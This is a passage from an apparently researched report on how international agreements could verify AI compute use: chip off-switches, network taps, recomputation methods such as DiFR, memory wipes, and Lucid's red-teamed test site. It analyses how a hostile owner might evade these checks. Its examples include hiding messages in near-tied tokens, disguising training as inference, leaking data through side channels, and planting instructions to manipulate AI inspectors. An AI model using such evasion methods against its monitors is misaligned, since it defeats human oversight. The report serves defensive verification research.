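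The off-switch also provides no evidence about how an owner uses a chip. A licensed chip could run any workload, so the authority would need other evidence before renewing the license.

### From a published design to a manufactured chip

Even if the developers published every circuit, a verifier would still have to check whether the factory had made those circuits. Software turns the published description into a layout, a factory prints the layout on silicon, and other companies package the chip and may load its keys. Someone could add a backdoor at any of these steps. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state subject to the rules might help design or make the device, and could leave a weakness for its own use. The owner, meanwhile, worries that a foreign manufacturer has hidden a way to spy on the chip or sabotage it.

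To detect altered chips, inspectors could take apart a random sample and compare it with the design. Petrie wants to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 chips or more. That is 1% of a fleet of a million, so a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including an altered chip. Assuming each chip costs $30,000, the inspectors would destroy $9 million worth of chips.

They would also have to recognize the alteration. If they recognized only one altered chip in ten, they would need a sample of about 3,000, costing $90 million. If their instruments could not detect the alteration, as might be the case with a change in doping, no sample would be large enough.

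The hardware designer Andrew Huang has developed a way to photograph a chip's circuits in infrared light without taking the chip apart. Silicon is transparent to infrared, so the camera can capture the circuits through the back of the chip. Huang found that the number of memory blocks in the Baochip-1x, whose logic design is public, matched the source code. This rules out a large hidden memory, but a change to a few transistors would be much harder to find.

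Inspection is easier on older chips with larger features. Huang also noted that a project to publish chip designs down to the transistors supported only 90 to 180 nanometer processes, far coarser than those used for AI accelerators. A separate guarantee processor could use an older process, but it might be too slow to encrypt a modern network link. The off-switch blocks must use the same process as the accelerator because they share a piece of silicon with it.

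Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs for some guard logic. Their regular structure may make physical changes easier to find, and loading different but equivalent versions of the logic can make many hardware backdoors impractical. Another option is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. The other two would outvote a processor with a backdoor, but all three could still share a flaw in the published design. A single compromised processor might also sabotage the accelerator. Cankaya's system avoids these difficulties by not requiring a digital chip that both sides trust.

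### Cheaper proofs for guard firmware

A guarantee processor also needs firmware, and a bug in that firmware could let the owner take control without touching the hardware. Formal proofs can rule out whole classes of bugs, but they used to take a great deal of labor. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*).

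A verifier wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program checks each proof and rejects invalid ones. Rival states could each run the checker on the same firmware. Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, expects that with enough effort "the defender just wins" in software, though he is less sure about physical and electromagnetic attacks.

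Anthropic's proofs cover less than a guarantee processor would need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to inputs under 64 MB in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that a program exits normally, without a crash or memory error. Several open security chips use RISC-V, so the method may carry over, but guard firmware would also need proofs that it follows its rules, for example that it never signs a certificate after a failed check.

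These proofs also depend on the processor carrying out every instruction correctly. An attacker can cause an error with a voltage glitch, which is a brief disturbance of the power supply, while the device checks a signature. An invalid signature may then pass, even if the firmware has no bugs. Designers can repeat important checks or add sensors that detect glitches, but they have to test these defenses on real hardware.

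A processor can leak secrets even if its firmware has been proven not to crash. Researchers use leakage contracts to specify what a processor may reveal through timing and similar effects. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) reports that current methods cannot verify such contracts for complex commercial processors. A small guarantee processor may be simple enough to verify.

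As proofs become easier to produce, people will still have to decide what to prove, which Kleppmann expects to become the hard part. The operation counter shows how a specification can be wrong. An interlock attaches its log before it sends data, but during a long transfer the accelerator may keep working and change the data still to come. Firmware could be proven to follow all five steps and still count too few operations. A proof checker could not find this error, because the firmware would match its specification. Petrie and Aarne noticed the problem and proposed adding an allowance to the log for work done during the transfer.

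## Amodo's network taps and recomputation pilot

Amodo, a hardware engineering company in Sheffield, is working on a method that, unlike FlexHEG and the off-switch, needs no new circuits beside or inside the AI chip. Network taps record what enters and leaves a group of servers, and a separate machine later repeats a random sample of the work to check whether it gets the same output.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps with a comparison method called DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs. The company was still building it in August 2026, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* by Tom Milton, who runs Amodo. There appear to be no published results from the pilot, though Amodo has published measurements for a supporting technique, wiping a server's memory. Cankaya's working paper gives the fullest account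 of how all the parts would fit together, but it describes a much larger system than the pilot.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose someone sends a question to a chatbot. In Cankaya's design, the check on the answer works like this:

1. The question reaches a group of servers through an optical cable, and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter in the cable sends a copy of the light to the tap.
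2. The tap computes a hash for each group of packets. It makes no attempt to work out where one message ends and the next begins.
3. The hashes leave on a cable that feeds both parties, so the prover and the verifier store the same list.
4. The prover recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the plaintext, meaning the readable traffic, and writes a manifest of which hashes belong to which job.
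5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover has to feed the matching plaintext into a set of isolated computers inside its own data center.
6. These computers confirm that the plaintext gives the recorded hashes. They then run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer.
7. If everything matches, the only thing that leaves the isolated computers is a short confirmation.

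The prover commits in the third step, before it can know which hashes the verifier will pick. If it later rewrote the plaintext to hide something, the new text would give a different hash. The verifier never receives the question, the answer or the model.

The prover fails outright if a plaintext is missing or altered. If a recomputed answer differs from the record, an investigation follows, because a technical fault may have caused the difference.

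The prover, the verifier and at least one third party each own a set of the isolated computers. Each set comes from different suppliers and receives the same inputs, and a result leaves only if all the outputs match. This rule lets a malicious machine leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a different output, because the verifier would see that no result appeared. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

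Large models need fast AI chips, which the verifier may not trust even in its own equipment. Cankaya would therefore put a small, simple computer in charge of the fast one. The small computer sends the fast one the question but not the prover's recorded answer, so a compromised chip has to do the computation and cannot pass the check by repeating that answer.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. In their Secure Gateway Device, processors that are not mutually trusted check each other's hashes. The device also contains an active warden, a filter that removes messages hidden in packet headers or timing. The most advanced warden that Cankaya knows of runs on a reprogrammed network switch, and nobody has built one as a fixed circuit, which would be harder to subvert. It is also unclear how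 a processor that detects a mismatch could raise an alarm that a state could not suppress.

Ordinary taps are a mature product. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But an exchange taps its own network for its own records and has no reason to evade the taps, so this use is little evidence of how well they would work against a prover.

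### Why the same computation gives different answers

The sixth step would be easy if a GPU always gave the same output for the same input. It often doesn't, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives exactly 100 million, since the format has too few digits for the difference. Hence

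(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors. The order in which it adds the partial sums can vary with the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles at once.

Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the text. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one at random, favoring high scores. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one is picked. Everything after that token may then differ too, because the model bases each new token on the ones before it.

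DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is a way to tell such differences from cheating (Karvonen et al., 2025, *DiFR: Inference Verification Despite Nondeterminism*). The prover records the seed used to generate the random numbers. The verifier's machine then feeds the recorded answer through the model and works out which token the model would have chosen at each position with the same random numbers. It always uses the recorded tokens as context, so an early difference doesn't affect later positions. This is also faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the positions together.

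If the recorded token isn't the expected one, the method measures how far its score fell below the expected token's. Rounding errors should produce a few small gaps, while a different model should produce more and larger ones.

The main tests used quantization, in which a provider stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory and money. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

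| Version | What it compares | Output needed to detect 4-bit quantization | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | The tokens of the answer | 300 tokens | Above 0.999 |
| Activation-DiFR | Compressed records of the model's internal values | 2 tokens | Above 0.999 |

The only extra data Token-DiFR needs from the prover is the seed. Activation-DiFR needs less output, but the prover must save additional records as the model runs.

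These results are strong evidence that the method can catch a company secretly serving a cheaper version of its model, but weaker evidence that it can catch a state that has studied the method and designs its cheating to pass. A high AUC also doesn't show how often honest work would fail. If one in a thousand checks of honest work looked suspicious and the verifier made 300 such checks a day, it would have a false alarm about every three days.

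The tolerance also gives the prover some room to cheat. When two tokens are nearly tied, it could choose between them to send a hidden message. If it could hide one bit in every 100 tokens, a cluster that produced a billion tokens a day could leak about 1.25 MB a day in answers that all looked normal.

### Repeating the arithmetic exactly

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya instead proposes reproducing the prover's rounding errors. The prover has to avoid operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first. It also has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes while the system is running, so the extra record can be as small as one number per step.

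With this information, the checking machine can add the numbers in the original order, even on a different kind of chip. The output should then match to the last bit, leaving no near-ties in which to hide a message. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using an emulator not yet optimized for speed. How fast the emulator needs to be depends on how many requests the verifier wants to check.

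Besides chat answers, the same cable carries file transfers, administrators' remote sessions and the messages that assign jobs to servers. Any outgoing data that the verifier cannot reproduce could hide something. Cankaya would like almost all outgoing traffic to be computable from what went in, but treats whether this is feasible as an open question.

A perfect match also doesn't show that the work was allowed. The verifier can compare the model's hash with a list of approved models, but someone or something still has to judge whether an answer helped with a forbidden task. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors inside the isolated computers. The prover could try to manipulate these inspectors by planting instructions in the text they read, and nobody has shown that they would be reliable against a state.

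### How many requests to check

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original work, so the scheme depends on random sampling. Cankaya's figure of a 95% chance that 300 checks catch a prover who falsifies 1% of its records assumes that a check never misses a false one. If a check detects a false record only with probability d, the chance that n checks catch a prover who falsifies a fraction f of the records is

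1 − (1 − f × d)^n

When f is 1% and d is one half, the chance of at least one detection in 300 checks is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78%. The verifier would need about 600 checks to get back to 95%.

That is a small burden, but it applies only if the misses are random. If a prover could disguise training so that it always passed, d would be zero and no number of checks would catch it. Tests against versions of an honest model that take less compute to run cannot rule out such a disguise. The verifier can get some idea of how hard it would be to build one only by having a red team try.

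Sampling might also make zero-knowledge proofs practical. These cryptographic proofs show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing anything else about it, so they would remove the need for isolated computers that handle the prover's secrets. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 300 such proofs would take one GPU about 67 hours. But an answer usually requires many passes, and the largest models are far bigger. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they don't naturally reproduce a GPU's rounding.

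### Where to put the taps

A tap at the edge of the building covers traffic between the data center and the outside world, while taps inside can also cover traffic between servers. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that edge taps cost under 0.01% of the cost of the data center and internal taps about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $10 billion data center, that would be less than $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. Cankaya's target for a complete verification system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%.

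The estimate for the edge assumes that the cables there carry at most 100 times as much data as customers' requests and answers. Cankaya lists the actual mix of traffic as an open research question, so the true cost could be higher.

The cheaper tap position also captures less traffic. GPUs that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, but none of it has to leave the building. A tap on the cables between racks would record much of this data but miss traffic within a rack. For inference, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around pods of a few hundred chips, each able to run a model by itself. Training would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal cables.

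According to Cankaya, Amodo compared several optical tap technologies for those fast cables by their effect on delay, reliability and link budget, which is how much light a connection can lose before it stops working. A simple glass splitter is easy to inspect because it has no electronics, but one that diverts half the light to the tap leaves only half for the receiver. The fastest cables send 53 billion to 112 billion symbols a second, and Amodo is still investigating whether they tolerate that loss under realistic conditions. If they don't, taps on the internal network could take longer to install and cost more.

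MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that in 2026 Amodo also built a prototype that limits each server tray's bandwidth with a programmable network card. Large training runs usually exchange far more data between servers than inference does. At 10 MB per second, for example, a tray would need about 28 hours to send one full update of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, while ordinary text would pass easily. MIRI's own experiments support this distinction between training and inference. A prover could reduce the delay by compressing the updates and sending them less often, so the slowdown depends on how well these methods work.

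### Traffic that never reaches the tap

If the prover sends data by a route that bypasses the tap, the tap computes no hash for it and the verifier can never sample it. The simplest such route is an extra cable, which inspectors would have to find. A server can also leak data through radio waves, sound or its power line. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* concludes that the cost of components should not prevent a verifier from limiting these leaks to the order of kilobits per second for each rack or pod. The defenses include shielded enclosures and jammers. Cankaya adds power-line filters but notes that the best existing ones are made in low volumes and assembled and tested mostly by hand.

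A limit of one kilobit per second would be very effective against some violations. At that rate, sending out the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would take about 250 years. But an answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kB of plain text, which would take 32 seconds. A prover could get around 2,700 such answers a day out of each rack, and more with compression. That may be enough for a forbidden use of an approved model.

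### Proving that a server's memory is empty

A prover training a model in secret also has to store the partly trained model somewhere. If it had to wipe its servers regularly and prove that nothing survived, it would lose its progress each time. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with such a proof on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and on a server with H200 GPUs.

The idea is to fill the memory so completely that no room is left for anything else:

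1. The verifier sends a short random seed.
2. The server uses it to compute a long series of labels, most of them hashes of earlier ones, and writes them over everything in its memory.
3. The verifier asks for the labels at random locations and sets a deadline for each reply.
4. If the server has kept other data in one of those locations, it has to recompute the missing label before the deadline.

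The proof is secure if q < γ, where q is the number of hashes the server can compute before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it needs to recompute a label. Amodo measured 40.9 million hashes a second on a 32-core processor, so q is 40,900 with a deadline of one millisecond. Amodo set γ at 65,536, so a server with a processor about 1.6 times as fast could break the condition. A shorter deadline would give the verifier a larger margin, and Amodo expects real replies to take much less than a millisecond.

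The procedure is slow because, for security, the server cannot use labels that are easy to recompute. Filling 130 GiB in one piece would require computing 9.1 trillion labels to get 4.4 billion usable ones, which would take about 61 hours at the measured speed. Amodo greatly reduced this time by dividing the memory into smaller pieces. Its first published results were wrong because the calculation left out part of the security requirement, and the company has since posted a correction.

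The two headline figures are for a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which Amodo did not wipe.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped on a Raspberry Pi with 2 GB | More than 1,900 MB | Measured |
| Hashing speed of the server processor | 40.9 million per second | Measured |
| Time to fill a 1 TB disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Deadline for each reply | 1 millisecond | Assumed |
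| GB200 tray without disks | About 43 minutes | Extrapolated from the H200 server |
| GB200 tray with 15 TB of disks | About 24 hours or more | Extrapolated from the 1 TB disk |
| Memory that cannot be wiped | Under 1 GiB | Expected, with further work |

The disks cause most of the delay. Amodo's test disk was advertised as writing 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB per second. The 24-hour figure assumes the server fills its disks one after another. If it had eight disks and could fill them all at once without slowing any of them, the wipe would take about three hours. Amodo plans to test parallel writing and is considering whether data centers could keep their disks outside the server trays.

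The length of a wipe matters because a server earns nothing while it is being wiped. A 43-minute wipe every day would use 3% of a server's time. A 24-hour wipe could happen at most every few days. Even a weekly one would use a seventh of the server's time, and it would leave the prover six days between wipes to work in secret.

A harder problem is that a server could use its neighbors' memory. According to Cankaya's figures, one server can fetch data from another's memory in one or two microseconds. That is hundreds of times faster than Amodo's assumed deadline, so a server could store the missing labels on a neighbor and retrieve them in time. The verifier would have to disconnect each server before wiping it, or wipe all the connected servers together. Amodo recognizes the need to wipe everything at once but has not demonstrated this on a group of servers. It also has not worked out how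 to wipe the memory in network switches.

### Amodo's grades for the field

Amodo also publishes a Verification SitRep, or situation report, that grades progress on this approach. It covers 17 engineering workstreams that would be needed for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for how the United States and China could slow down AI development together. Lucid and *Fides*, an open-source software testbed built around the same plan, both summarize the grades. Between them, they identify the grades of 12 workstreams:

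| Grade | Workstreams |
|---|---|
| Active | Recomputation algorithms; workarounds for inference that does not repeat exactly |
| Uncertain | Memory wipes |
| Not on track | Security of the recomputation servers; reporting of results; assurance that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; wardens against side channels |
| Not started | New types of tap and bandwidth limits; a reproducible inference system; reproducible network traffic; red-teaming of recomputation |

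Neither summary gives a grade for the other five, which include passive optical taps and shielding against side channels. *Fides* counts four workstreams as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. These add up to 18, so the tally either contains a mistake or includes one workstream twice.

People are working on the algorithms, which they can test with software and rented GPUs, but neglecting the tasks that determine whether a hostile owner could get around the system. For example, even excellent recomputation would provide little assurance if nobody could show that the taps were on all the right cables.

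Amodo is grading a field in which it works and seeks partners and funding. The low grades suggest that it hasn't exaggerated its progress, but it might exaggerate the gaps, since these are a reason to pay for more engineering. Lucid isn't a neutral source either, because it repeats the grades to explain why it needs its own test site. The summaries don't give the grading criteria, so "not on track" could mean that a task is technically stuck or only that it has too few people. Still, nobody appears to have published a test that contradicts the grades.

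A shortage of people is at least part of the explanation. Milton estimates that about 15 engineers worldwide work full-time on verification for international agreements, fewer than one for each workstream. He puts total spending on the research so far at less than £15 million and perhaps as little as £5 million. These are rough figures from an article that asks the British government to invest, and Milton acknowledges that Amodo would benefit. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, written after a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, Cankaya also calls the field tiny and short of talent and money.

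### What outsiders can check

Karvonen and colleagues published the code for DiFR, and *Fides* adapts that code into its own version. Amodo has explained its wiping method in enough detail for others to criticize it, but appears not to have published the wiping program's code or a design for the pilot's taps.

No outside audit of the pilot is on record. *Fides* simulates some attacks on its version of DiFR, and one simulation shows that a cheat who always matches the model's most likely token can still be caught. But the paper says it did not attack the real system, and its training and inference records are artificial. It also cannot test the cables, splitters and locks that the scheme depends on.

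Cankaya's working paper has a clear threat model in which the attacker is a state. Amodo also aims to verify agreements between the United States and China, and Milton says that red-teaming will need the skills of national security agencies. The company does not appear to have published a threat model for the pilot or said whether an attacker would be allowed to open the rack or move a cable.

Amodo has its own small cluster in the north of England, but it has not reported running any customers' work there or elsewhere with the taps in place. The wiping experiments and the bandwidth limiter are at the second stage, bench demonstration, but the complete pilot has not publicly reached it.

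Milton has asked the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, to review the pilot. He also suggests a more ambitious step, in which the institute would try to pass off training as inference. This would test the sampling formula's assumption that more checks eventually catch a cheat. The institute could start with the recomputation software before the taps are finished.

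## Lucid Computing's test site with an independent red team

Lucid Computing has an agreement for a test like the one Milton has only suggested for Amodo's pilot, in which a government institute would attack the equipment. In the summer of 2026, Lucid announced an 18-month project in Europe in which a government-funded research institute will host its verification equipment and try to defeat it. The institute runs computing clusters for domestic users, and Lucid says the institute has agreed to put the equipment in the path of its live work. If the project goes to plan, it will be an attacked pilot, the fourth of the five stages.

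For the first version, Lucid will retrofit two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Retrofitting is harder than designing a server from scratch, but it is the more useful test because most of the chips that an early agreement would cover are already in use.

### Three claims about two servers

Lucid wants to be able to prove three kinds of claim without revealing the institute's models, data or customers:

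| Claim | Main evidence | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing takes place | An identity anchored in the server's hardware | An audit of the server's physical location |
| How the servers are used | A signed list of jobs | Power and network measurements that don't fit the jobs |
| Which model is loaded | Attestation by enclaves | A model that differs from the one on the list |

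The parts are supposed to check one another. In Lucid's design, a job leaves the following evidence:

1. A control board built around an FPGA starts before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware of the other components and gives the server its identity.
2. A signed job manifest lists the work that the server is supposed to do.
3. Enclaves in the server's processor and GPUs attest to the software and the loaded model.
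4. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper, which limits the flow of data, enforce the network rules and measure the traffic. They also send inference requests to servers at random, presumably so that the operator cannot keep one honest server for inspections.
5. The control board signs measurements of the server's power use.
6. An "assurance node" inside the cluster compares all of this with the manifest and the agreed rules, then issues a receipt. Each receipt is linked to the previous one by a hash, so nobody can quietly remove or change an old one.

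Suppose the operator declares light inference overnight but trains a different model. The enclaves should report software that doesn't match the declaration. If the operator has forged the attestation, the server will probably still draw more power than light inference needs, and the network card may record training data coming in. To hide the training, the operator has to falsify each of these records and make them agree.

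A smarter operator could hide training by declaring heavy inference, so that high power use looks normal, and by loading the training data slowly over several days. The eight GPUs in a server exchange data over internal links, so training on one server doesn't have to send that data through the network card. The verifier would then depend mostly on the enclaves and on whether the power measurements can distinguish training from heavy inference.

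Some of the layers also share components. The control board holds the server's identity and signs its power readings, so an attacker who took it over could undermine both of the first two claims. An attacker who controlled the assurance node could issue clean receipts whatever the other parts reported. Lucid says overlapping layers avoid dependence on a single root of trust, but this is true only if the verifier can examine the evidence behind a receipt.

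Customers of Lucid's commercial product can check an enclave's attestation without trusting Lucid. Lucid Computing's *Independent Attestation Verification* describes a downloadable file with the chip's signed statement, the software hashes and the certificates that lead back to the chip's manufacturer. A customer can check these with the manufacturer. Power and network readings have no equivalent outside authority, because Lucid's own equipment produces them.

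The third claim depends heavily on enclaves. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) lists Intel's TDX among the mechanisms Lucid uses. TDX was one of the products that researchers broke with cheap memory devices in 2025. Lucid is aware of the problem. It is recruiting researchers through MATS, an AI safety training program, and MATS's *Lucid Computing* lists a possible project to find out what an attacker with physical access to an enclave can achieve.

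Lucid's network card records measurements of the traffic but never copies or keeps all of it. This approach is easier for customers to accept than the taps in Cankaya's design, where the prover has to save its traffic for later checks. But it prevents the verifier from picking an old answer and re-running the computation that produced it. Lucid also intends to develop such recomputation and have it attacked in its partners' research clusters.

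### The institute attacks and Lucid repairs

The project's most valuable feature is that the builder and the attacker are separate. The institute has technical authority over the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid does not review in advance. Lucid builds the system and fixes what the attackers break. The two agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results are published even if they are negative.

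This rule prevents Lucid from strengthening only the parts it knows the attackers will target, or from dropping an awkward component from the test. Mithril's audit of BlindAI shows why such a rule is useful, since the audit left out the client that checks the attestation.

Using the host as the attacker also makes the test more realistic. The institute controls the building, the technicians, the power and the network, so it can give the red team almost everything a dishonest owner would have. An outside security firm attacking over the internet would face a much harder task than a real prover would.

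The planned attacks fall into seven classes:

- tampering through JTAG, a debugging port, or through the flash memory that stores firmware
- forged attestations
- false power readings
- hidden network routes
- flooding, or overloading the system
- side channels
- physical tampering

Every major part of the design is exposed to at least one of these attacks. Lucid's list omits altering components before they reach the institute and recruiting the institute's staff, both of which a state could do. It also omits using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya considers the hardest violation to catch. In that case, the location, job type and model could all be as declared.

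Lucid hasn't named the institute or its country. A government deciding whether to rely on the results would want to know who funds the institute, whether it has other business with Lucid, and whether a rival state influences it. Lucid mentions "world class security experts", and Amodo calls the red team government-funded, but neither gives the team's size, budget, experience or working time. It is also unclear whether the attackers will get the source code and circuit designs.

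Without spare servers, the red team's physical tests will probably be the least aggressive part of the project, even though physical access is the owner's main advantage. Each server contains $240,000 worth of GPUs, assuming $30,000 per GPU, and the institute's users need both servers for their work, so the institute may be reluctant to let anyone drill into them. A state could buy ten more servers and destroy nine while practicing.

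Another gap is how unfixed flaws will be handled. If the red team finds a mistake in Lucid's firmware, Lucid can fix it and the institute can publish, but publishing a flaw in an Nvidia or Intel chip could put thousands of other customers at risk. Security researchers usually give the manufacturer time to respond first, often 90 days. That would be reasonable here too, but a delay without a fixed end would allow a negative result to go unpublished indefinitely. Lucid plans to publish the protocol as the parties actually used it, so outsiders may not learn of any exceptions until the project is over.

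### A 10% error and three other targets

Lucid has set four acceptance targets. The system should estimate computation from power use to within 10% on H100 benchmarks. It should detect any unauthorized movement of the GPUs and any network traffic above an approved threshold. Lucid should also fix every High or Critical flaw found during the test cycle.

Only the first target has a number. A 10% error equals the work of 1.6 GPUs on the test site's 16 GPUs, but 10,000 GPUs in a cluster of 100,000. If each of those 10,000 performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, they would reach 10^26 operations, the training limit used as an example for flexHEG, in about 290 days.

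The error would be this large only if it were systematic, meaning that the estimates were all wrong in the same direction. Suppose instead that each server's estimate had an independent random error of typically 10%. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers, so the typical error in the total would be

10% / √12,500 ≈ 0.09%

or the work of about 90 GPUs. But the servers would all have the same type of sensor, the same calibration and the same software for converting power into computation, so they would probably share some of their errors. A prover could also create a systematic error on purpose, by writing software that does more computation per watt than the benchmarks.

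The target looks ambitious but possible for honest work. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that predicted the power use of H100 servers during training with a mean error of 11.5%, compared with 27% to 37% for simpler methods based on the manufacturer's rated maximum power.

That model predicts power from computation. Lucid needs to estimate computation from power, which can be less accurate because a server draws power even when idle. Suppose a server draws 3 kW when idle and 10 kW at full speed, with power rising steadily in between. At half speed it draws 6.5 kW, 3.5 kW of it for the work. A 10% error in the total, or 0.65 kW, then becomes an error of about 19% in the estimate of the work. Lucid could therefore meet its target on benchmarks that keep the GPUs busy and still miss it on a lightly loaded server.

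The comparison also needs a reliable count of the work the GPUs did. The "GPU utilization" that standard tools report doesn't provide one, because it only shows how much of the time the GPU was active. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that this metric doesn't measure how efficiently the chip was computing. A GPU that spends much of its time waiting for data from memory can still appear fully used.

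Scher and Thiergart think it is unclear how closely power use follows a chip's utilization, especially if the owner is trying to mislead the verifier. They estimate that a developer could hide training from checks on chip utilization by making it less efficient, and say that power measurements have similar problems. Their example is training at a 20% higher cost, which a state could easily pay.

Power measurements could also help identify the type of work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) lists recordings of the current that Nvidia H200 GPUs draw during training, inference and other work, including training hidden in declared inference. If a verifier compares new readings with reference recordings of honest work, an owner who tampered with the references could make cheating look normal. The red team should therefore be allowed to interfere both while Lucid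 calibrates the sensors and afterwards.

The other targets are too vague to judge. Lucid hasn't said how soon the system must detect that a GPU has moved, and an alarm after a month would give a smuggler plenty of time. It also hasn't published the traffic threshold. If the threshold were 1 MB per second, a prover could stay just below it and still send out a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, in less than 12 days.

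The target for fixing flaws depends on how the project rates them. Under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale from 0 to 10, a High rating starts at 7.0. A flaw that requires physical access scores at most 6.8 if the damage stays within the affected component, even if it gives the attacker complete control. This suits companies that mainly fear remote attacks, but it means Lucid could meet its target without fixing a flaw that lets the owner forge every power reading. Rating each flaw by whether it lets someone make a false claim would avoid this. The target is also easier to meet if the red team is weak, because Lucid only has to fix what the team finds.

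### What a failed attack would prove

If the red team gets a false claim past the system, then a team with its skills, access and time can beat that version, and Lucid knows what to repair. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the system may be secure or the team may have missed something.

Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that a new system has a serious flaw, and that the red team would find such a flaw half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a flaw exists falls to

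(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 67%

That is progress, but not enough to justify relying on such a system against a hostile state. If the team had a 90% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that the flaw exists despite a clean report would fall to about 29%. How much a clean report lowers that chance therefore depends heavily on how good the attackers were.

A failed attack is evidence of security only against attackers with similar skill, time and access. A private team of experienced professionals might match OC3 on RAND's scale, although it would have an owner's access. Nexithon Technologies reports that Lucid closed a $13 million seed round in November 2026. If Lucid spent all of it on attackers, that would be 1.3% of the $1 billion available for an OC5 operation. No private red team can fully imitate such an operation, but giving the team secrets that a state would have to steal,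 such as the source code or a signing key, could make up for some of the difference.

The date of the test matters too, because AI tools for finding software flaws are improving quickly. A team might spend three months searching the control board's firmware and find nothing, and a year later a newer model might find a flaw in the same code within a day. The old result would then no longer be good evidence of the firmware's security. Physical attacks should become easier more slowly, since they still require instruments and manual skill. A useful report would state which AI tools the attackers used and for how long, and the institute or someone else would repeat the software tests as better tools appeared.

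Lucid's plan to publish an open-source reference architecture would help with this, since other teams could attack their own copies.

### What existed by December 2026

Public descriptions of the project's progress are inconsistent. Lucid writes that it is "building and operating" the test site, but in the same announcement it asks for suggestions "as we kickstart this project". Amodo, writing after July 28, 2026, says Lucid is already operating the site and fitting instruments to racks of H100 servers. Neither identifies a component that is installed and working.

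Lucid expects to have prototypes of the control board and the network card at the end of the project, so they were probably unfinished when it began. According to Nexithon Technologies, part of the seed money is for a dedicated verification cluster and first deployments with AI companies, data-center operators and public bodies. It isn't clear whether that cluster is the one at the institute.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published measurements, attack reports or test plan from the site. Some of the hardware may be running, and the red team may have started, but on the public evidence the complete system is still at the first stage, paper design. This is not a sign of trouble, because the project should run until around the beginning of 2028.

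By then, Lucid intends to publish the job manifest and receipt formats, instructions for installing the devices, the power estimator's results, and reports of the flaws found. Much of this could be useful even if the red team defeats the system. Another company could adopt the manifest format, and a government could reuse the attack methods on a different device.

Lucid, which has about 15 employees, also has a commercial interest in a good result because it sells both verification and its own computing services. Nexithon Technologies notes that it is easier for a company to produce a receipt for its own racks than to add verification to somebody else's cloud. The institute's servers are a test of the harder case.

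### A real building in Sunnyvale

Lucid's other site, in Sunnyvale, California, shows why a real data center is not enough. Lucid offers researchers free space in a production facility there to install monitoring equipment if they agree to publish what they learn. It has one cabinet, with overhead fiber and a connection to Lucid's research systems. Lucid was still considering whether to add GPUs and didn't guarantee any. The site also had no NVLink or InfiniBand, a fast network that often connects servers during training.

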